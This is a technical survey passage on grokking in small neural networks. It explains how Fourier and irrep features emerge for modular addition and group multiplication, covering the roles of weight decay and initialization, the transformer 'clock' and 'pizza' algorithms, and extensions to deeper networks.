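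### Features from a random part of the table

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks when the sinusoidal features themselves persist when some data are missing. He uses squared loss and divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the labels using almost random hidden features. Next, each hidden neuron learns separately. Finally, the neurons begin to influence one another.

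In the middle stage, each neuron's input weights climb an energy function. For a neuron with activations σ(u(a) + v(b)), the energy is found by adding up the activations over all training pairs with the same answer, subtracting the mean, and taking half the sum of squares over the answers. On the full table with a quadratic activation, the energy is proportional to

Σ_k |û(k)|² |v̂(k)|².

Tian proves that, for odd p, every local maximum has a single frequency. As in the margin proof, concentrating the weights pays: dividing the energy of u and v equally between two frequencies halves the sum. The phases do not appear in it, so the energy function does not favor evenly spread phases. (The theorem's printed statement ties v to a mirror image of u, which for modular addition is more restrictive than this formula.)

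These maxima remain when training uses a random subset of pairs whose size is a constant times p log p. For larger non-abelian groups, an irrep of dimension d needs about d² times as many pairs. Tian tested this on networks of 2,048 neurons and found that the fraction of the table needed for generalization fell roughly as (log p)/p as p grew, in line with the theorem.

Near the boundary, the optimizer's learning rate also affects which features are learned. With 20% of the table at p = 127, Adam found sinusoids at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorizing features at 0.005. The memorizing features had higher energy, so sinusoids can be stable local maxima on a partial table without being the best ones.

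The last stage favors frequency coverage because, if the hidden layer has learned only some irreps, the gradient changes so that the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones. This result is for squared loss and a quadratic activation. It resembles the analysis by Kunin and colleagues, in which a fitted frequency drops out of the utility.

### A grokking run in detail

He et al. followed a network through grokking at p = 23. They trained it on a random 75% of the 529 pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. The network had tied inputs, so it gave the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a).

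It first learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders. By about step 1,000, it had mastered these, but its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero. It then memorized the one-order pairs too. Training accuracy reached 100%, and held-out accuracy rose to about 70%.

The network could reach 70% without learning to add, because a + b = b + a. When a ≠ b, the mirror image of a held-out pair has a 75% chance of being in the training set, and memorizing one order then gives the right answer for both. Pairs with a = b have no separate mirror image, so symmetry alone would give an accuracy of about 72%. The accuracy map confirms this explanation, since the network failed on every held-out pair whose mirror image was also missing from the training set.

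The hidden features were less random than this accuracy suggests. When memorization ended, at about step 2,200, the phases were roughly aligned and most of the weights had begun to concentrate on one frequency per neuron, with smaller amounts at others. He et al. call this a perturbed Fourier solution.

Until about step 10,000, the weights kept growing while the leftover frequencies shrank, and the held-out loss fell sharply. After that, the training loss was close to zero and weight decay dominated. The total norm fell, and held-out accuracy rose slowly to 100%. On this account, the loss builds up the dominant frequency while weight decay removes the others.

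The timing is plausible. If this run used the paper's usual learning rate of 0.0001, decay removes 0.02% of each weight per step, so a component that receives no other gradient halves about every 3,500 steps. Between steps 2,200 and 10,000, it would lose about 79% of its amplitude and 96% of its energy. But by step 2,200, decay could have removed only about a third of the amplitude, so it is unlikely to have produced the early concentration by itself.

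He and colleagues do not report a matching run without weight decay, so their account of the cleanup relies on the order of events and the changing norm.

### How decay can keep the features changing

Tian provides such a control for squared loss. He trained networks of 2,048 neurons on 40% of the table at p = 71, averaging over 15 random seeds. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

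The mechanism depends on the error left after fitting. Suppose the hidden features are still random but numerous enough to fit every training label. Without weight decay, the output layer can reduce the error to zero, and then no gradient reaches the hidden layer. Decay makes the best output weights slightly too small, so a small error remains. Tian shows that, for small decay, this error produces a gradient on the hidden layer that is proportional to the decay coefficient and points towards higher energy.

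Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive a more general version for homogeneous networks with squared loss and L2 decay. They split the target into components according to how easily the current features can fit them. If Λ measures this ease for one component, D is the homogeneity degree and λ is the decay coefficient in suitable units, the fraction of the component that remains unfitted is

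Dλ / (Λ + Dλ).

The fraction is 1% when Λ = 99Dλ and 50% when Λ = Dλ, so weight decay leaves the largest relative errors in the directions that the current features represent worst.

They then follow a single Fourier component and find that the remaining error can strengthen the corresponding features, while decay weakens them. This second part is an approximation that neglects interactions between frequencies. It also assumes that error along a component strengthens features along that component, which homogeneity and symmetry do not guarantee.

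In a ReLU network trained on half the table at p = 97, periodic structure kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already saturated for much of that period. Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 networks at p = 23 with different learning rates and decay coefficients. Among the networks that generalized, the time until held-out accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay). Networks with too little decay were still memorizing after 24,000 updates, and those with too much failed to generalize or even to fit the training data.

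According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, earlier work on homogeneous networks also found a delay that is inversely proportional to weight decay and grows as the logarithm of the initial weight scale. This timing doesn't prove that features are forming, because ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features, can grok on the same timescale, as Pracher and colleagues note. The changing periodic structure is more direct evidence that features are forming.

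### Generalization without decay

If a lasting error drives feature learning, other sources of error should be able to replace weight decay. One is the error present before the network fits its training data. Tian shows that when the output weights start very small, the gradient reaching the hidden layer soon contains the same useful signal that decay provides later. Starting the output weights at zero sped up feature learning in his experiments.

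The initial scale also mattered in the runs by Mohamadi and colleagues. Reducing the initial weights narrowed the gap between training and held-out accuracy and eventually removed it, although both accuracies then rose more slowly. Tian cites work by Liu and colleagues in which networks with small initial weights grokked regardless of weight decay, while those with large initial weights needed weight decay to grok.

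A large initial learning rate can have a similar effect. Using one, Tian confirmed Gromov's report of grokking without regularization, which he attributes to the stronger early gradient to the hidden layer. He also suggests that plain stochastic gradient descent can succeed without weight decay because it takes longer than Adam to fit the output layer.

Cross-entropy is itself a source of error, since it never reaches zero at finite weights and, in exact arithmetic, would always leave some gradient. The results of Prieto and colleagues fit this explanation. Softmax collapse prevented grokking, and avoiding the collapse allowed grokking without regularization. One of their remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which keeps the predicted probabilities from approaching 0 or 1 too quickly. The maximum-margin limit theorem relies on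 the exponential tail of cross-entropy, so it does not explain grokking under StableMax.

Networks can learn the features without weight decay. Gromov's unpenalized networks developed periodic weights, and the theorems in which training selects a single frequency include no decay term. But when a network has large initial weights and fits its labels quickly under squared loss, decay may provide the only gradient that can still change the hidden layer. In Tian's runs at p = 71, networks generalized only with decay.

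When the features form early, as in the run at p = 23, weight decay seems mainly to remove what is left of the other frequencies. Its strength affects how long this takes. The tighter phase alignment that Gromov found under AdamW is consistent with this, but those runs changed the optimizer as well as the decay.

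## More hidden layers and attention

Most of the proofs so far rely on the network having one hidden layer, which makes the output a sum with one term per neuron. Adding a second hidden layer or an attention mechanism changes that form, whereas changing the penalty or holding out training pairs does not.

### What the sum over neurons makes possible

Neuron i contributes w_i σ(u_i(a) + v_i(b)) to the logits, and this term involves no other neuron's weights. The average class-weighted margin is therefore a sum with one term per neuron, so the maximum-margin proof reduces to finding the best single neuron. The theorems about training use the same property. When the logits are small, the dominant part of the loss is also a sum over neurons, so each neuron trains almost independently.

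With two hidden layers, the network becomes

f(a,b) = Σ_j w_j σ(Σ_i W_ji σ(u_i(a) + v_i(b))).

Suppose σ(x) = x² and two neurons in the first layer send h_1 and h_2 to a neuron in the second. That neuron computes h_1² + 2h_1h_2 + h_2². The middle term is a product of both outputs, so the contribution of one first-layer neuron depends on the output of the other. Small initial weights don't remove this dependence, because all three terms shrink at the same rate.

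These products also allow the logits to contain frequencies that the weights don't. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, a second quadratic layer can turn a wave of frequency k in a + b into one of frequency 2k. The proof that every frequency must appear therefore fails with two hidden layers, because it assumed that only neurons of frequency k can produce a logit wave of frequency k.

Part of the margin argument still holds with more hidden layers. The limit theorem of Wei and colleagues requires the network to be homogeneous but does not limit its depth, and a ReLU network with D hidden layers and no biases is homogeneous of degree D + 1. As the penalty vanishes, the normalized margin of its global minimizers therefore still approaches the maximum. However, none of the theorems discussed here describes the deep networks that attain this maximum.

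A transformer breaks the proofs differently. It first maps each input number to an embedding vector. Attention then collects a weighted mixture of these vectors at the position where the network gives its answer, and a hidden layer of ReLU neurons processes the mixture. If the attention weights are s(a,b) and t(a,b), the input to a neuron is

s(a,b)u(a) + t(a,b)v(b),

apart from a constant. The neurons' contributions still add up, but all the neurons share the attention weights and the embedding, so we can't optimize one neuron alone. The softmax inside attention also breaks homogeneity.

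If s and t are constant, the neuron's input is again the sum of a function of a and a function of b. A one-block transformer (one round of attention and one hidden layer) with fixed attention is therefore close to the one-hidden-layer network with tied inputs.

### A transformer with five frequencies

The best-known example of Fourier features comes from a network that none of the theorems cover. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 113. It had embeddings of dimension 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the addition table, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW with strong weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs quickly but generalized only after about 10,000 steps.

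Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network significantly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the neurons to the logits was almost entirely a combination of cosines and sines at these five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its norm. A weighted sum of five terms cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the sum left out was mostly noise.

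Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is stronger evidence than a Fourier plot, because it shows the network depends on those frequencies.

Five frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer comfortably from the wrong ones. If all five cosines have equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6. A quadratic network with six neurons per frequency would reach 48% of γ* with these five frequencies.

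Most neurons also matched the single-frequency prediction. A quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency approximated their activations well, and their output weights contained only that frequency. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other primes, training fractions and numbers of layers.

### The clock and the pizza

The same circular embeddings can support more than one algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described above the "clock". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), the clock represents a and b as rotations, combines the rotations with a trigonometric identity, and rotates back by each candidate c. Combining rotations requires products such as cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p). Attention can help form these products because it multiplies embeddings by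 weights that depend on the inputs.

The alternative, the pizza, adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying. Their sum is

2cos(πk(a−b)/p) · (cos(πk(a+b)/p), sin(πk(a+b)/p)).

This vector points along half the required angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The hidden layer then doubles the angle, which removes the sign ambiguity. But the strength of the signal depends on a − b, whereas the clock's signal is equally strong for every pair. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart, and found the pizza algorithm in transformers with uniform attention.

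This agrees with the one-hidden-layer calculation. The ReLU neuron analyzed earlier produces the same factor, |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, and a transformer with uniform attention resembles a network with tied inputs. The pizza algorithm is therefore close to what He and colleagues found in their tied ReLU network. The clock algorithm uses multiplication that such a network cannot perform before its hidden layer.

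Zhong and colleagues also found that one model can contain several algorithms in parallel. Finding sinusoidal embeddings and a few frequencies is therefore not enough to identify the computation, and one also has to measure how the logits vary with a − b.

### Irreps in several groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended this kind of analysis from addition modulo 113 to other groups, including S_5. They studied networks with one hidden layer and one-block transformers like those Nanda and colleagues used. They compared the logits with the characters χ(abc⁻¹) of the group's irreps and tested the match by removing components from the network.

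The networks consistently used irreps, but each network used only some of them, and which ones it learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. This supports the general mechanism but contradicts the claim that a network uses every irrep.

Marchetti and colleagues predict that lower-dimensional irreps come first. They suggest that this order was hard to detect in these networks because the preference is weak for products of two elements. Their theorem covers one hidden layer and tiny initial weights, so applying it to the transformers is an extrapolation.

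### Irreps or cosets?

Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), interpreted the circuits of networks trained on permutation groups in terms of cosets instead of irreps. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In S_5, for example, the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Each of its five left cosets consists of the 24 permutations that send object 1 to the same place.

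A small construction shows how the two readings can describe the same neuron. Label the five objects with the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and write x(m) for the label of object m. Choose two objects i and j, and set

u(a) = x(a⁻¹(i)) and v(b) = −x(b(j)).

The product ab, which applies b first, sends j to i exactly when b(j) = a⁻¹(i). In that case u(a) + v(b) = 0. The weight v(b) depends only on b(j), so v is constant on left cosets. Similarly, u(a) depends only on a⁻¹(i), so u is constant on right cosets. The neuron tests whether the product belongs to the coset of permutations that send j to i.

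It is also a single-irrep neuron. The 5×5 permutation matrices split into the trivial irrep and an irrep of dimension four. Because the labels sum to zero, u and v lie entirely in the four-dimensional irrep.

Two ReLU neurons compute |u(a) + v(b)|. If we take one such pair for each of the 25 choices of i and j, and let it lower the logits of all answers that send j to i, the logit for c is

−Σ_j |x(a⁻¹c(j)) − x(b(j))|.

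This is zero for c = ab and at most −2 for every other answer. So 50 ReLU neurons can solve all 14,400 entries of the table with one of the six nontrivial irreps. (Subtracting the mean from each output vector puts the output weights in the same irrep and doesn't change the answers.)

However, the two descriptions are not equivalent. The 12 permutations in S_5 that map the pair {1, 2} to itself have ten left cosets, and a function that is constant on these cosets can mix irreps of dimensions one, four and five. Conversely, a neuron can use a single irrep without being constant on any useful cosets. For example, in the two-dimensional irrep of S_3, the function y·R(b)z generally takes six values, but it takes only three if z points to a corner of the triangle, because one reflection then leaves z in place.

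Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed an account that combines the two. According to Marchetti and colleagues, its main claim is essentially that the coefficient matrix of each weight vector has rank one. The weights then have the form y·R(b)z for two fixed vectors y and z, as in the S_5 example.

The single-irrep theorem of He and colleagues also predicts this, because it shows that each neuron's three coefficient matrices converge to rank one. It does not show that some subgroup fixes the vector z, so it does not by itself explain the coset pattern.

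Neither account contradicts single-irrep neurons. A neuron would contradict the prediction only if its weights were constant on cosets and also contained several irreps.

### Which irreps a network needs at any depth

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) prove a limit that does not depend on additivity. They consider networks whose embeddings contain only a chosen set of irreps. Let K be the subgroup of elements that every irrep in the set maps to the identity matrix. The network cannot distinguish these elements from the identity, and no later layer can restore the lost information, so a network of any depth can multiply at most a fraction 1/|K| of the pairs correctly.

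On S_5, the sign irrep has the same value for all 60 even permutations, so a network that uses only this irrep can reach an accuracy of at most 1/60. Each of the other nontrivial irreps is faithful, meaning that it maps different elements to different matrices. Every nonzero frequency modulo a prime is faithful too, so avoiding this kind of limit never requires a second frequency. But modulo 15, frequency 3 has the same value for 0, 5 and 10, so a network with only this frequency can answer at most a third of the pairs correctly.

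They also trained networks on 40% of the S_5 table. These had a hidden ReLU layer and a separate learned embedding for each operand. Over 20 runs, the median network took 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. When they confined the embeddings to one four-dimensional irrep, the median fell to 150 steps. Without this restriction, the embeddings moved towards such a subspace long before test accuracy rose.

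Jeong and colleagues define the target as all 16 dimensions spanned by the matrix entries of that irrep, because the margin-optimal readout needs every entry. A network can answer correctly with fewer dimensions, and the 50-neuron network above uses only four for each operand.

### Deeper networks and transformers in 2026

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also applied their fixed-length training steps to deeper networks. They were again studying how networks learn when the loss is nearly flat, so they judged the results mainly by loss and accuracy.

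At p = 31, they trained bias-free ReLU networks with two to five hidden layers of 256 neurons. A rule that ignored held-out results selected a stretch of training around the peak of the loss, on which the averaged loss stayed within 3% of that peak. A run passed if

- at least three quarters of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90% fell within this stretch;
- the final held-out accuracy was at least 99%;
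- the Fourier fraction of the last hidden layer (the share of activation energy in functions of a + b) rose by at least 0.02; and
- the network classified every training pair correctly at each check within the stretch.

A depth succeeded if at least 37 of its 40 runs passed.

The transformers had the same basic layout as the one used by Nanda and colleagues, but with a normalized final vector and an adjustable factor that multiplied the logits. Here the training loss could rise, but it could not fall more than 3% below its running maximum. Held-out accuracy had to meet the criterion on all held-out pairs and also on the pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was held out. The second check excludes answers copied from a memorized mirror image. The other requirements were similar.

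| Network | Prime | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | 31 | 34 of 40 |
| 3 hidden layers | 31 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 hidden layers | 31 | 39 of 40 |
| 5 hidden layers | 31 | 38 of 40 |
| Transformer, 1 block | 61 | 5 of 10 |
| Transformer, 1 block | 89 | 10 of 10 |
| Transformer, 1 block | 113 | 10 of 10 |
| Transformer, 1 block | 149 | 7 of 10 |
| Transformer, 2 blocks | 113 | 0 of 25 |

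The results depend heavily on tuning. With four hidden layers and the same recipe, none of 20 runs at p = 23 passed, and neither did any of four runs with twice the width. At p = 47 and 61, with a recipe retuned for three and four layers, 155 of 160 runs met a looser criterion, but only nine met the original one. The transformers passed only if the factor on the logits shrank slowly during training.

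Some of the networks that failed had still learned addition. In ten of the two-block runs, the network reached 99% held-out accuracy but later began to misclassify training pairs. Six of these runs ended below 99%.

In the runs at p = 47 and 61, the first hidden layer reached a Fourier fraction of only about 0.1, close to the 0.114 calculated earlier for single-frequency ReLU neurons. The last hidden layer gained between 0.38 and 0.69, depending on the setting. So later layers can remove much of the noise that a one-hidden-layer network has to cancel in its output.

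The frequency counts are more directly relevant to the theorems. In three one-hidden-layer runs, at p = 31, 61 and 101, every frequency carried information about held-out answers while held-out accuracy was still below 5%. In the one-block transformers, only 6 to 13 frequencies carried such information when accuracy reached 50%. A linear readout that weighted all frequencies equally lagged behind the transformer. At p = 113, restricting the readout to the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs put it ahead of the transformer in all ten runs.

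A vector of 128 dimensions has room for the cosine and sine of all 56 frequencies, so lack of space does not explain the small number of frequencies at p = 113. AdamW does not explain it either, since both kinds of network used fixed-length steps. But the transformers also had shared embeddings, attention and less training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The small number agrees with the logarithmic growth that McCracken and colleagues predict for networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers.

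### Long products with fewer neurons

Depth has a clearer advantage for products of many elements. Marchetti and colleagues' one-hidden-layer construction uses (m+1)2^(m−1) neurons per frequency, which grows exponentially with the number of summands m. They trained 2,205 networks with different widths, group sizes and values of m from 2 to 6, and the width needed for a good fit grew in line with this formula.

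Their recurrent construction avoids the exponential growth by multiplying two elements at a time. Take a quadratic network that computes the product of two elements exactly. Its output weights turn the hidden state into the encoding of the product, and its left input weights turn that encoding into an input for the next multiplication. Combining these two steps in one matrix gives

h_new = σ(W_left W_out h_old + W_right x_next).

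After each step, W_out h is the product of all the elements read so far. The same neurons work for every sequence length. For p = 47, the six-neuron groups described earlier give a width of 138, whereas the one-hidden-layer construction for ten numbers needs 129,536.

A feedforward network can instead multiply neighboring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes log₂ m hidden layers if m is a power of two. For four numbers modulo 47, the layers would have 276 and 138 neurons. Marchetti and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Liu and colleagues that transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate all finite-state systems of this kind.

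In both their constructions, neurons of different irreps never mix, so every neuron keeps a single irrep at every layer. The constructions prove only that such solutions exist. Training could find other solutions or none, and the paper's analysis of training covers one hidden layer. As partial evidence that training can find such solutions, they trained recurrent networks on pairs of numbers added separately modulo n. These networks learned irreps one at a time, and the matrix that carries the hidden state forward became approximately block-diagonal by irrep, as in the construction.

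### The five predictions in deeper models

The evidence is strongest for single-frequency neurons, at least in the one-block transformer of Nanda and colleagues. A neuron in a later layer has no weight vectors u and v over the input numbers, so the prediction for that neuron has to be about its activation over the whole table. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan report Fourier fractions for whole layers, which cannot show whether each neuron has one frequency.

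Phase alignment needs a similar change. The condition can instead compare a neuron's output phase with the phase of the a + b wave in its activation. With one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, this is the original condition. In the transformer modulo 113, the fit to cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) shows that the phases match in the network as a whole, but it does not test whether they match in each neuron.

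The definition of frequency coverage applies unchanged to the embedding and the logits, and coverage fails in both. For the neurons of a middle layer, whether coverage holds depends on how one assigns them a frequency. Networks of every depth still need a faithful set of irreps, which is a weaker requirement than coverage.

None of these studies reports whether the phases within a frequency are evenly spread. There is also less reason to expect an even spread, because later layers can remove noise that a single hidden layer must cancel by balancing phases.

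The attained margin is the hardest prediction to extend. In a deep network, the weight W_ji is an output weight of one neuron and an input weight of another, so the L_{2,3} norm has no obvious counterpart. For a bias-free ReLU network, one can normalize the margin by dividing it by the appropriate power of the ordinary norm of all the weights, but the largest possible normalized margin is unknown. With learned attention, rescaling the weights can change the network's answers, so the normalization needs a new definition.
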